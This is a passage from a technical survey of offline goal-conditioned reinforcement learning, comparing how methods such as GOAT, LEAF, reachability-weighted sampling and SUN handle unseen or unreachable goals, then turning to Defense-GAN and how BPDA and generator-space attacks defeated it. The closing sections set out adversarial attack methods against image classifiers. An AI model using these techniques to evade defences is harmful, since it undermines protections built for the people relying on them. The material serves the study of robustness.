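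The method assumes, often wrongly, that any departure from the recorded actions misses the goal, unless another trajectory shows the robot recovering. If the delivery robot always passed a pillar on the left, passing it on the right gets a value near zero, even if that route is just as good. But underestimates do less harm than overestimates in offline learning, because the policy favors overestimated actions and avoids underestimated ones. CQL, the conservative algorithm that HiGoC uses, applies a similar penalty for a different reason. Chebotar and colleagues note that, under CQL's analysis, sampling actions in this way can make $Q$ a lower bound on the true value of unseen actions.

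The penalty applies to unseen actions, and all the goals used in training come from the dataset. Nothing directly lowers the value of an unseen goal, so the penalty's effect on these goals depends on how the network generalises.

Relabelling within one trajectory also leaves out goals that would take several trajectories to reach. Suppose one recording runs from the lobby to the copy room and another from the copy room to the kitchen, but none runs from the lobby to the kitchen. Goal chaining can pair the lobby with the kitchen because it gives each trajectory a second goal drawn at random from the whole dataset. The reward at the trajectory's last step is the current value estimate $Q(s_i,a_i,g)$ for reaching that goal from there. Once the network has learned that the kitchen is reachable from the copy room, the value passes back to the lobby. If nothing in the data connects the two places,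 the negative actions should lower the estimate.

The real-robot data came from another project and contained over 800,000 episodes, more than six months of continuous operation on seven KUKA arms. The policies that collected the data did not take goals as inputs, and their success rates on 12 tasks ranged from 5% to 55%. Chebotar and colleagues trained one policy on all the data and ran 50 trials of each of three skills: picking out a particular object, rearranging objects, and placing an object in a container. Container placing had the lowest success rate, 66%, which fell to 8% without goal chaining. Q-learning with relabelled goals but no negative actions scored 0% on every skill.

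In simulation, Actionable Models also tested random goals from the dataset as negative examples instead of negative actions. The robot then learned only the simplest of four tasks, probably because a random goal often comes from another scene and is too easy to tell apart. Plain imitation of the recorded actions did worse than Actionable Models on all four tasks. The comparison didn't include imitation that favours the better recorded actions, a method that later did well on unseen goals.

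The test goals were about as favourable as they could be. For each trial, an operator put the objects in the desired arrangement, photographed it as the goal, and then moved the objects to random starting positions. Every goal was therefore valid and showed the scene the robot would work in. The robot also handled some objects missing from the training data, such as a towel and a rubber cord, but the paper gives only examples, without success rates.

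### How GOAT's benchmark makes goals unseen

*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested offline methods on 26 simulated tasks. In most of them, a robot arm reaches for a point or pushes, lifts or slides an object to a target position. In the others, a robot hand brings its fingers to given positions. Nine tasks draw starts and goals from the same region as the training data, and the other 17 don't.

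To build the datasets, Yang and colleagues ran a trained policy with random noise in its actions, and kept only trajectories whose achieved goals all lay on one side of a boundary. In one dataset, the object stays on the right side of the table. In others, it stays within 0.15 of its initial position, or below a height of 0.6. In the unseen tasks, the start, the goal or both lie across the boundary. For the hand tasks, they didn't split the high-dimensional dataset and changed only the scale of the test goals.

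In four of the 17 unseen tasks, only the starting position is new, and the goal lies in the familiar region. In the other 13, the goals are ordinary positions somewhat further away, higher up or on the other side. The benchmark contains no impossible goals, so it can measure how much excessive caution hurts performance but not how much rejecting a bad goal helps. Each task's score is the average success over 200 random goals, whereas a planner or an adversary would look for the goals where the agent does worst.

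### Weighted imitation and pessimistic values

GOAT, which Yang and colleagues propose, uses weighted imitation: it copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a high estimated advantage, much as HIQL does with subgoals. WGCSL is an earlier weighted imitation method. CQL+HER combines the CQL penalty with hindsight relabelling. It resembles Actionable Models, but it is Yang and colleagues' own implementation, not the robot system. MSG+HER trains five value networks and subtracts $c$ times their disagreement from their average value.

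| Method | Approach | Familiar tasks (%) | Unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT with expectile regression | Weighted imitation | 91.2 | 70.9 |
| GOAT | Weighted imitation | 90.3 | 67.9 |
| WGCSL | Weighted imitation | 88.1 | 62.1 |
| GoFAR | Weighted imitation without relabelling | 83.3 | 40.5 |
| CQL+HER | Maximises a pessimistic value | 68.7 | 46.5 |
| MSG+HER | Maximises a pessimistic value | 68.5 | 43.1 |
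| DDPG+HER | Maximises an ordinary value | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Behavioural cloning | Plain imitation | 59.5 | 21.7 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that pessimism inhibits generalisation to unseen goals, but their figures support a narrower claim. DDPG+HER is CQL+HER with the penalty set to zero, and adding the penalty nearly doubled success on unseen tasks. Chebotar and colleagues similarly found 0% success without negative actions. Both papers also found that a pessimistic value function beats plain imitation.

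On the six groups of reaching, pushing and lifting tasks, CQL+HER trails WGCSL by about 4 points on familiar tasks and about 10 on unseen ones. The clearest case is lifting an object higher than in training. CQL+HER succeeded every time at familiar heights and 44.6% of the time at new ones, compared with 98.6% and 66.6% for WGCSL. The overall averages don't show this widening gap, since CQL+HER trails by 19 points on familiar tasks and 16 on unseen ones. They include the sliding and hand tasks, which CQL+HER barely learned.

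Varying $c$ in MSG+HER is a more direct test because the rest of the algorithm stays the same. Raising $c$ from 1 to 5 improved success on both familiar and unseen tasks. Raising it from 5 to 7 increased success on familiar tasks from 68.5% to 69.9% but reduced it on unseen tasks from 43.1% to 39.4%. These differences are small, and the paper gives no error range for the averages. Still, we would expect this pattern if moderate pessimism corrects harmful overestimates and stronger pessimism starts to suppress useful actions.

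Yang and colleagues also built a simple test in which a point moves across a plane and the best policy is to head straight for the goal. The training goals lay mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. With ten clean trajectories, WGCSL reached 40% of goals on a circle twice as large, and CQL+HER reached 1%. CQL+HER never exceeded 9% with any of the five penalty strengths tried, so it did not fail just because the penalty was too strong. Better coverage from 50 noisier trajectories removed most of the gap, with WGCSL reaching 81% of goals and CQL+HER 75%.

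Weighted imitation is conservative too, since it trains the policy only on recorded actions. The most successful version of GOAT also lowers its value estimates, using expectile regression that penalises overestimates more heavily than underestimates. This raised success on unseen tasks by 3 points for both GOAT and WGCSL, but adding CQL's penalty to WGCSL didn't help. Success on unseen tasks seems to depend on whether the policy copies good actions or searches for high values, and on how the algorithm implements conservatism.

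*GOPlan* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, applies caution to predictions about the environment. It trains several models of how the environment responds to actions and uses them to simulate routes to goals taken from other trajectories. It discards a route if the models' predictions differ too much at any step, and trains the policy on the rest. On four of GOAT's groups of tasks, a version that also plans at run time outperformed WGCSL by nearly 20% on average. The paper also tests Actionable Models on ten standard tasks, where its average return was 31.6, compared with 28.2 for plain imitation and 36.1 for WGCSL. The three methods ranked in the same order in GOAT's benchmark.

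### The generalisation bound

The theory behind GOAT compares a learned policy $\pi$ with an ideal expert $\pi_E$. The value that $\pi$ loses depends on how often its actions differ from the expert's at test time. That difference is at most the difference in training plus a distance $d_1(T,S)$ between the test and training distributions of starts and goals. Since nobody has the true expert, the policy imitates a stand-in $\hat\pi_E$, made by weighting the recorded actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in value is then at most

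$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\hat\varepsilon(\hat\pi_E,\pi)+\varepsilon(\hat\pi_E,\pi_E)+d_1(T,S)+\sqrt{\frac{\log 2|\Pi|+\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}\right].$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $m$ is the number of training examples and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network could represent. The first term in the brackets measures how badly the policy imitates the stand-in, and the second measures how far the stand-in is from the expert. Better weights reduce the second term, and relabelling reduces the last term by adding examples.

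The bound gives reasons for GOAT's design, but it can't explain success on goals far outside the data. If the training and test distributions don't overlap, as when everything moves from the right side of the table to the left, $d_1$ is at its maximum of 2. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.98 and a maximum reward of 1, the bound then exceeds 10,000, even though no policy can lose more than 50.

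Yang and colleagues prove that a uniform training distribution minimises the worst case of $d_1$ over a family of possible test distributions. GOAT moves closer to uniform by giving more weight to rare combinations of state and goal, which it identifies by disagreement among five value networks. MSG+HER responds to the same kind of disagreement by lowering values. But reweighting can't create examples where none exist. The theorem also requires a limit on how concentrated the test distribution can be. If test cases may all fall in one hundredth of the space, the worst-case distance is 1.98 even with uniform training, and it approaches 2 as they concentrate further. Uniform training therefore offers almost no guarantee in the extreme case of an adversary who sends one carefully chosen goal.

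The ablations suggest that choosing good actions to copy matters more than the weights for rare examples:

| Component added | Success on unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 21.7 |
| Hindsight relabelling | 28.8 |
| Advantage weights | 53.1 |
| Heavy discount on weak examples | 62.1 |
| Five value networks | 63.4 |
| Weights for rare examples | 67.9 |
| Expectile regression | 70.9 |

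The weights for rare examples need tuning for each group of tasks, and the authors call this setting unstable. Even with a 70.9% success rate, someone who tried five random unseen cases would have an 82% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Refusing good goals and accepting bad ones

None of these experiments measures a filter's errors, so the counts of goals below are invented. Suppose the delivery robot receives 200 unfamiliar goals, of which 150 are good and 50 are bad. A loose threshold refuses 10% of the good goals and accepts 20% of the bad ones. A strict threshold refuses 50% of the good goals and accepts 2% of the bad ones. The last two rows use the success rates of CQL+HER and the best version of GOAT on unseen tasks to show how the agent's competence affects the choice of threshold.

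| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Good new goals refused, out of 150 | 15 | 75 |
| Bad goals accepted, out of 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Good new goals reached, at 46.5% success | 63 | 35 |
| Good new goals reached, at 70.9% success | 96 | 53 |

The strict threshold keeps out nine more bad goals, but it also gives up 28 successful deliveries with the weaker policy and 43 with the stronger one. Considering only these effects, strictness is worthwhile for the weaker policy if a bad goal does more harm than about three lost deliveries, and for the stronger one if it does more harm than about five. A strict filter therefore gives up more successful deliveries when the agent generalises better.

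A strict threshold helps less against a planner that searches through many candidate goals. Out of 10,000 bad candidates, about 200 would still pass, and the filter would still reject half of the good new goals. A filter strict enough to stop all the bad ones would probably reject nearly every new goal.

Conservative value estimates could help by lowering the scores of the bad goals that pass. HiGoC trains for this using perturbed goals, but Actionable Models doesn't, because its negative examples are bad actions for recorded goals.

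### Which tasks to train on

Training on a wider range of goals should leave fewer good goals that the agent can't achieve, but a wider range can include many useless ones. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) examines this problem for agents that are given a reward function instead of a goal state. A task is a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, and the reward in state $s$ is $\phi(s)^\top z$, where $\phi(s)$ is a learned description of the state. Most earlier methods train on vectors drawn uniformly from all directions.

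Many of those vectors reward combinations of features that the agent can hardly affect, so every policy earns nearly the same return. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the variances of the agent's possible behaviours along the main directions of feature space, the variance of returns across policies, averaged over uniform tasks, is

$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i.$$

If behaviours vary in only ten directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the variance averaged over all $d$ dimensions is 0.2 when $d=50$ but only 0.01 when $d=1000$. As this average shrinks, the differences between good and bad policies become hard to distinguish from training noise.

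Bendib and colleagues instead take tasks from the data. For a random piece of a recorded trajectory, their algorithm adds up the discounted features $\phi(s_t)$ and scales the sum to length 1. The result is the task vector that gives that piece its highest reward. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to 10,000 such vectors and train the policy on samples from the mixture. Across three simulated walking or running robots and several ways of learning $\phi$, this improved performance in 13 of 15 comparisons, by 20% on average. A further comparison shows what the fitted mixture adds:

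| Source of training tasks | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions, uniformly | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole recorded trajectories | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Pieces of recorded trajectories | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Mixture fitted to the pieces | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Tasks taken from pieces of trajectories beat uniform ones. The mixture does better still, which the authors attribute to interpolation between recorded tasks. For Quadruped, the improvement over uniform sampling is less certain because the uniform scores vary by 124 points between runs. Whole trajectories work badly for Quadruped because they often contain long stretches after the robot has fallen. Adding uniform tasks to the mixture generally made performance worse.

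This is consistent with GOAT's theorem in favour of uniform training, because GOAT spreads its weight over recorded states and relabelled goals, all of which the data show to be possible, while uniform task vectors cover every direction in an abstract space. Both results support training broadly within what the agent can do, and the mixture extends that range slightly by interpolation.

The test tasks, such as running backwards or doing a flip, were new to the agent, but people had chosen them as plausible for these robots. Bendib and colleagues didn't search for task vectors that would make the policy fail. They also acknowledge that feasible behaviours that are rare in the dataset will be rare in the fitted distribution. Frequency alone can't correct this, but an estimate of what the agent can reach might.

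## LEAF, reachability-weighted sampling and SUN: learned and recorded reachability

A reachability filter estimates whether the agent can get from its current state to a proposed goal. Unlike a filter based on familiarity, it could reject the locked store room and accept a corner that the robot has seen only once. Most such filters are neural networks trained on past trajectories, and they can be badly wrong about inputs unlike their training data. The alternative is to record the transitions the agent has made and accept only goals that those transitions lead to. A cleverly chosen goal can't add a transition to the record, but the record omits every place the agent hasn't been.

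### LEAF's reachability network

LEAF (Latent Exploration Along the Frontier) is a method for robots that set their own practice goals. Bharadhwaj, Garg and Shkurti (2020) introduced it in *Dynamics-Aware Latent Space Reachability for Exploration in Temporally-Extended Tasks* to make the robot spend its exploration time at the edge of the region it can already reach, rather than inside it. They trained a network called ReachNet to find that edge.

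The training labels come from the number of steps between two states in one episode. The algorithm encodes each camera image with a VAE and stores every pair of codes $(z_i,z_j)$ with $i<j$, along with the gap $k_{ij}=j-i$. For a budget of $k$ steps, the label is

$$\text{label}(z_i,z_j,k)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k_{ij}<k,\\ 0 & \text{if } k_{ij}>\alpha k,\end{cases}$$

where 1 means reachable and $\alpha$ is between 1.2 and 1.5. (The paper prints the 1 and the 0 the other way round, which contradicts its own description of the network's output.) With $k=20$ and $\alpha=1.3$, states fewer than 20 steps apart count as reachable and states more than 26 steps apart as unreachable. Training skips the pairs in between, to keep the two classes distinct. ReachNet takes both codes and the budget as inputs and predicts the label.

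The positive labels are correct because the robot did make the journey in fewer than $k$ steps, but a negative label can be wrong. If the robot wandered for 60 steps and ended close to where it started, the pair is labelled unreachable in 20 steps. Each pair comes from a single episode, so the robot eventually reached the second state even in the negative examples. ReachNet therefore learns to tell near from far, from examples that include no impossible goals. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also treat reachability as symmetric, which is wrong when a door locks behind the robot.

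### Setting the frontier

After the first quarter of training, LEAF computes a frontier at the start of each episode. It draws codes from the VAE's latent distribution and finds, for each step budget $k$, the share that ReachNet classifies as reachable from the start within $k$ steps. A budget passes if this share is at least 80%. The paper doesn't specify which budget to choose when several pass, but the smallest seems sensible, because a longer budget should only add reachable states. With that choice, if 790 of 1,000 codes are reachable within 29 steps and 810 within 30, the frontier distance $k^*$ is 30, and the frontier consists of the 20 codes that need all 30 steps.

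LEAF picks the frontier code closest to the episode's final goal and sends the robot there without exploration noise. The robot then continues towards the final goal with noise added to its actions. LEAF is designed to choose final goals beyond the frontier, so it uses ReachNet to set how far the robot travels before exploring, not to reject goals. Episodes get longer during training so that the robot practises nearby goals before distant ones.

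A simplified analysis in the paper shows why this could help. A random walk of $T$ steps typically ends about $\sqrt T$ steps from its start, which is 10 steps for $T=100$. If the robot instead spends the first 50 steps going straight to a frontier 50 steps away and walks at random for the remaining 50, it ends about $50+\sqrt{50}\approx 57$ steps away. The calculation assumes that the robot nearly always reaches the frontier.

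Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared LEAF with Skew-Fit, which favours rarely seen goals, and with a version of Go-Explore, which returns to places it has visited before exploring further. LEAF clearly beat Skew-Fit on a task that combined pushing a puck with moving the arm elsewhere, but its advantage on an easier task wasn't statistically significant. On a real robot arm, LEAF learned to put a peg in a hole and Go-Explore didn't. The paper reports an average improvement of 30% in its abstract but 20% in its introduction. Each simulated result comes from three training runs. These experiments measure the robot's final performance, so they give only indirect evidence about ReachNet's accuracy.

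The assumption that the robot reaches the frontier is questionable. *Exploring the Edges of Latent State Clusters for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Cui and Zhu, 2024) points out that a policy still in training often can't reach rare frontier goals and may revisit familiar areas instead. The paper's method groups states that the current policy can easily travel between and takes candidate goals from the edges of these groups. It then simulates the policy's attempt at each candidate in a world model and chooses the one whose simulated end point looks most worth exploring. A candidate can therefore be useful even if the policy falls short of it, though the choice depends on the world model's accuracy.

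### Adding negative examples from other trajectories

A more recent network corrects some of ReachNet's weaknesses. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that planners using LeWorldModel can choose paths that are short in latent space but impossible to follow within the available steps. Their method, RC-aux, trains a classifier $R(z,z',h)$ to predict whether $z'$ is reachable from $z$ within $h$ steps, and the order of the two states matters. Like LEAF, it uses later states from the same trajectory as negatives when they are more than $h$ steps away. It also uses states from other trajectories, which it treats as unreachable for any $h$. The classifier trains on the world model's predicted codes as well as on encoded images, because it will have to judge predicted codes during planning. Zhao and colleagues train their evaluator on generated targets for a similar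 reason.

RC-aux improved success in four of five matched comparisons. In a task with a wall, where latent distance predicts travel time poorly, it succeeded 83.6% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the original LeWorldModel. Sommer and Schilling also found that where distance and travel time differ, a learned value function fixed failures that more search did not.

The planner can use the classifier to adjust the cost of a candidate route $\tau$:

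$$C(\tau)=C_{\text{base}}(\tau)\cdot\max\big(m,\;1-\lambda R(\tau)\big).$$

Here $C_{\text{base}}$ is the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1, $m$ is a small positive floor, and $R(\tau)$ is the highest reachability score of any intermediate state on the route. The formula lowers the cost of reachable routes but doesn't raise the cost of unreachable ones. With $\lambda=0.5$, a route with a base cost of 1 and a perfect reachability score has a final cost of 0.5. A false shortcut with a base cost of 0.4 and a score of zero keeps its cost of 0.4, so the planner chooses it. Because $R(\tau)$ is the highest score along the route, a single overestimate can also lower a route's cost.

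### Training a classifier without labelled unreachable goals

States from other trajectories are often reachable, but RC-aux would label them unreachable. For example, goal chaining joins the lobby to the kitchen by way of the copy room. Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, avoid labelling such states unreachable by using positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on known positives and unlabelled examples that may be positive or negative.

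The positives $P$ pair a recorded state and action with a later state from the same trajectory. The unlabelled examples $U$ pair them with a random goal from the whole dataset. Suppose that a fraction $\eta$ of the unlabelled pairs is reachable and that these pairs resemble the known positives. The average of any quantity over $U$ is then $\eta$ times its average over $P$ plus $1-\eta$ times its average over the unreachable pairs $N$. Rearranging gives the loss on unreachable pairs without having to identify any:

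$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_N[-\log(1-C)]=\mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-C)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[-\log(1-C)],$$

where $C$ is the classifier's output. The full loss adds the usual term for positives and stops the estimate on the right from going below zero:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[-\log C]+\max\Big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-C)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[-\log(1-C)]\Big).$$

(This is the standard form; the paper's version has a misplaced minus sign.) Yang and Pajarinen set $\eta$ to 0.5 instead of estimating it. If only a tenth of random pairs are reachable, this subtracts too much and the classifier accepts too many goals. They accept false positives to avoid missing reachable goals. It is also doubtful that the two kinds of reachable pair resemble each other, because a path that joins two trajectories is often longer than one within a single trajectory.

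The classifier's only input is the value estimate $Q(s,a,g)$, which it converts into a score between 0 and 1 with a logistic curve. Higher values give higher scores, so the classifier keeps the value function's ranking of goals and adds only a cutoff between reachable and unreachable. It will therefore also overrate any impossible goal that the value function overrates.

### How the weights enter training

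Reachability-weighted sampling changes the data that the agent learns from and doesn't block any goal at run time. For each recorded state and action, the algorithm draws a random goal and gives the example the weight

$$w(s,a,g)=\frac{e^{C(Q(s,a,g))}}{\tfrac1N\sum_{k=1}^N e^{C(Q(s,a,g_k))}},$$

where the $g_k$ are other random goals. The value function and the policy both train with these weights. The exponential keeps every weight above zero in case the classifier has wrongly given a reachable goal a low score. It also makes the filter weak, because $C$ lies between 0 and 1 and one goal can have at most $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of another. If half the random goals are unreachable and the classifier is perfect, unreachable goals still make up 27% of the weighted data. If nine tenths are unreachable, they still make up 77%.

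Even so, the gains were often large. Yang and Pajarinen tested the method on simulated robot arms and hands, using datasets that mixed expert and random trajectories. The table shows average scores for TD3BC, an offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, before and after adding the weights.

| Share of expert data | Push an object | Pick and place | Rotate a block | Rotate an egg |
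|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.2 → 34.2 | 28.2 → 31.6 | 32.8 → 49.4 | 34.0 → 48.2 |
| 30% | 11.8 → 30.1 | 16.7 → 26.2 | 23.2 → 27.4 | 26.7 → 31.8 |
| 10% | 4.6 → 28.3 | 3.6 → 23.8 | 17.9 → 17.5 | 7.8 → 20.7 |

In the pushing and pick-and-place tasks, the benefit was greatest with the least expert data. Yang and Pajarinen conclude that the benefit shrinks when expert data are scarce, which is true of rotating a block but not of these two tasks. The weights made little difference to another algorithm, MCQ, on the same two tasks. With 50% expert data, its pushing score rose only from 37.9 to 38.1.

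In a small maze, Yang and Pajarinen plotted the weights for goals at each position. Their method gave unreachable areas lower weights than reachable ones, whereas a rival method gave high weights to some clearly unreachable places. Yang and Pajarinen acknowledge that their method depends on reliable value estimates.

### Recorded transitions in SUN's analysis

Two of the same researchers later took part in a study that includes a different kind of filter. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, propose a way for an exploring agent to choose goals that are both novel and reachable. An appendix analyses SUN-UCB, a simplified version for environments with a finite number of states. It keeps the set $E_t$ of all transitions $(s,s')$ that the agent has made up to step $t$, and accepts the goals

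$$\mathcal{G}_t=\{g: g\text{ is reachable from }s_0\text{ along transitions in }E_t\},$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent then chooses the accepted goal with the highest value of $\hat V(s_0,g)+\beta U(g)$. Here $\hat V$ is the average discounted return from past attempts at the goal, and $U$ measures uncertainty and falls as the agent makes more attempts.

Yang and colleagues prove that this filter is sound and monotone. Soundness means that it accepts only reachable goals. The agent made every transition in $E_t$, so each has a positive probability under some action, and a path built from them has a positive probability too. Monotonicity means that a goal stays accepted once the filter has accepted it, which holds because the agent only adds transitions to $E_t$. Neither property depends on a statistical estimate, so the filter rejects an unreachable goal however uncertain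 or attractive it looks.

This matters because uncertainty dominates the choice of goal. The analysis sets $\beta=2/\varepsilon$ for a target accuracy $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\beta$ is 20, so a difference of 0.06 in uncertainty outweighs any possible difference in value. Without the filter, the agent would keep choosing an unreachable goal until the goal's uncertainty fell. That takes on the order of $\log(SAT/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ attempts for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $T$ steps and failure probability $\delta$. With 100 states, 4 actions, a million steps and $\delta=0.05$, this is roughly 2,300 attempts at each unreachable goal.

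### One untraversed door

Suppose the delivery robot has made three short runs, from the lobby to the copy room, from the copy room to the kitchen, and from the meeting room to the balcony. A door connects the kitchen to the meeting room, but the robot has never gone through it.

$$\text{lobby}\rightarrow\text{copy room}\rightarrow\text{kitchen}\;\dashrightarrow\;\text{meeting room}\rightarrow\text{balcony}$$

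From the lobby, the filter accepts the lobby, the copy room and the kitchen, although no single run went from the lobby to the kitchen. It rejects the meeting room and the balcony, even though the robot has photographs of both and could reach them. Once the robot has gone through the door, the filter accepts both places and never removes them. It never accepts the picture of the robot inside the wall, because no transition leads there.

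In the published analysis, every episode starts from the same state, so the accepted goals are the states the agent has visited. The soundness proof also holds when episodes start from different states, as they do here.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the environment's rules don't change. If the robot entered the store room last week and somebody locked it this morning, the filter still accepts the store room as a goal. To correct this, the filter would have to delete old transitions, and then it would no longer be monotone.

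It also requires each recorded state to include everything that affects what can happen next. Suppose a robot reaches a corridor without a keycard in one run, and in another run starts in that corridor with a keycard and enters a laboratory. If the record stores both visits to the corridor as the same state, it contains a path to the laboratory that the robot can't follow without a keycard.

Soundness doesn't guarantee competence either. If each of three transitions happens only one time in ten, the whole path succeeds about one time in a thousand, and the filter still accepts it. The path also starts at $s_0$, so a robot that has since gone through a one-way door may be unable to use it.

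The filter may also never discover a reachable goal. Before the agent has made any transitions, the only accepted goal is the starting state, which it has already reached, so the episode ends immediately and the record stays empty. Under SUN-UCB as written, the agent therefore never moves. Some initial random actions could fix this, but Yang and colleagues note that these might all happen to leave the agent where it is. AdaGoal, an earlier method, has the opposite bias. It initially treats every goal as reachable and gradually discards the distant ones, so it doesn't miss reachable goals but attempts some it should not.

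### How the deep-learning version differs

The version of SUN that Yang and colleagues tested with neural networks doesn't use the recorded-transition filter. It scores a goal by

$$\mathrm{SUN}(g\mid s)=\frac{V(s,g)}{n_g},$$

where $V$ is a learned value between 0 and 1 and $n_g$ estimates how often the agent has been near $g$. An exact $V$ would be zero for every unreachable goal, so such goals would never win. A learned $V$ only has to be slightly wrong. If a reachable goal has a value of 0.8 and 100 visits, it scores 0.008. An unreachable goal with one visit and a mistaken value of 0.01 scores 0.01, and the agent chooses it.

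Two features reduce the damage. The candidates come from the agent's stored experience, so all of them are real states, though some may be unreachable from where the agent is now. The agent also drops a goal if $V$ falls below its level at the time of selection. This can catch a mistake after the agent sets out, but not if $V$ stays high while the agent pushes against a wall.

Yang and colleagues measured how often the agent chose unreachable goals in two grid worlds, one with isolated rooms and one with a room that the agent can enter but not leave. Including $V$ in the score cut this rate to about an eighth of the rate with novelty alone. SUN also explored more of the space than AdaGoal and another recent method, DISCOVER, in nearly all the test environments. These results support using the learned score to guide exploration, but they don't cover the filter in the appendix.

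### What a search can exploit

A planner or an adversary can try many images until a learned classifier wrongly gives one a high score. The classifier in reachability-weighted sampling would offer a planner almost no extra protection, because an image that misleads the value function also misleads the classifier. ReachNet is a separate network, but it is trained only on states that the robot reached. Searching for goals does not change a record of transitions, so an unreachable state stays out of the record however many candidates the searcher tries.

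A strict filter based on recorded reachability excludes anything new. It would have rejected all the new goals in GOAT's benchmark, although the best policies often reached them.

A recorded filter also needs a way to match a goal image to a state in the record. Robots almost never see the same image twice, so the match has to allow some difference, and it would probably rely on a learned encoder. An adversary could look for an image whose encoding is close to the kitchen's but which makes the policy do something else. A long enough search would find errors in the matching, just as it would find errors in a learned classifier.

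The robot can limit the damage by giving the policy the matching stored photograph instead of the submitted image. The adversary can then choose only among places the robot has already been. The adversary can still send the robot to the wrong one, and a false match can send it to the kitchen when an honest user asks for the new meeting room.

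## Defense-GAN: projecting inputs onto the manifold, and how the defence failed

Replacing the submitted goal with a stored photograph is a simple form of projection. A more flexible form replaces the goal with the nearest image that a generative model can produce, so the robot isn't limited to its stored photographs. The best evidence on how well projection withstands an adversary comes from image classifiers. An attacker makes a small change to an image so that the classifier mislabels it. If the changed image lies off the data manifold, moving it back should restore the right label. In 2018 Defense-GAN seemed to do this almost perfectly for handwritten digits, but by 2019 attackers could fool it on 97% of them.

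### Searching for the nearest image

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) builds its projection from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns a short random code $z$ into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. The defence needs only the generator, which is trained on clean images.

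To classify an image $x$, the algorithm draws $R$ random codes and improves each one by $L$ steps of gradient descent on the squared distance

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2.$$

It keeps the code $z^*$ with the smallest distance and gives $G(z^*)$ to the classifier in place of $x$. The main experiments used $L=200$ and $R=10$. The algorithm can optionally reject the image as a likely attack if the remaining distance is above a threshold.

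The generator has learned to produce clean digits, so it should be able to reproduce the digit in $x$ but not the attacker's change. Samangouei and colleagues tested this on MNIST with four classifiers and three attacks. Accuracy fell to between 1.7% and 33.1% without a defence, but stayed between 91.6% and 98.9% with Defense-GAN, even though the attacker knew the networks and the random starting codes.

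Their results also suggest that a more exact projection isn't always safer. The table shows one MNIST classifier's accuracy on clean images and on images that an attacker prepared using a substitute network.

| Descent steps | Clean images (%) | Attacked images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7 | 79.6 |
| 100 | 97.3 | 89.5 |
| 400 | 98.7 | 93.3 |
| 1,600 | 99.6 | 90.8 |

A longer search reproduces clean images more faithfully, but eventually it reproduces part of the attacker's change as well.

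Samangouei and colleagues argued that the search also makes the defence hard to attack. Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the input image, and here that gradient must pass back through every descent step. As evidence, they reported that raising $L$ from 25 to 200 increased one classifier's accuracy under attack from about 95% to 99%. But for the classifier in the table, the same increase in $L$ raised accuracy on clean images by about 6 points, so the gain under attack may come from better reconstruction rather than from added resistance to the attack.

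### Misclassified images that the generator can produce

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference. Seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

They saw a warning sign in the original tests of Defense-GAN. One attack could change an image by any amount, yet it fooled even the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time. It should always have succeeded, since it was free to turn a 3 into an 8. The low success rate showed that the attack's search had got stuck, so it was poor evidence that the defence was robust.

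Athalye and colleagues avoided the descent loop by searching over the generator's codes. For each test image $x$, they minimised

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier gives the wrong label and $c$ sets its weight. The gradient passes through the generator only once, and the search succeeded on every image in under a minute. The result is an image that looks like $x$, gets the wrong label and is already an output of the generator. Its nearest generator output is itself, so a perfect projection would return it unchanged. On average, the change had to be 1.46 times as large as the change that fooled the undefended classifier. Perfect projection would therefore have made the attacker's task a little harder, but no more than that.

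These images didn't fool the real Defense-GAN, because its inexact search moved them to slightly different images. The defence was thus more robust with a flawed projection than it would have been with a perfect one. To attack the flawed version, Athalye and colleagues used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real projection $g$ to see what the classifier $f$ receives, but computes the gradient as if $g$ had returned its input unchanged:

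$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

This reduced accuracy to 55%.

BPDA was more effective against PixelDefend, which searches near the input for an image with high likelihood under a PixelCNN. PixelDefend's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack was 46%, and BPDA reduced it to 9%. The house-number experiments showed that PixelCNN likelihoods are an unreliable guide to which images belong to the data, even without an attacker.

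### From 96% to 3%

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, completed the attack on Defense-GAN. They searched for generator outputs that stay misclassified when the projection shifts them slightly:

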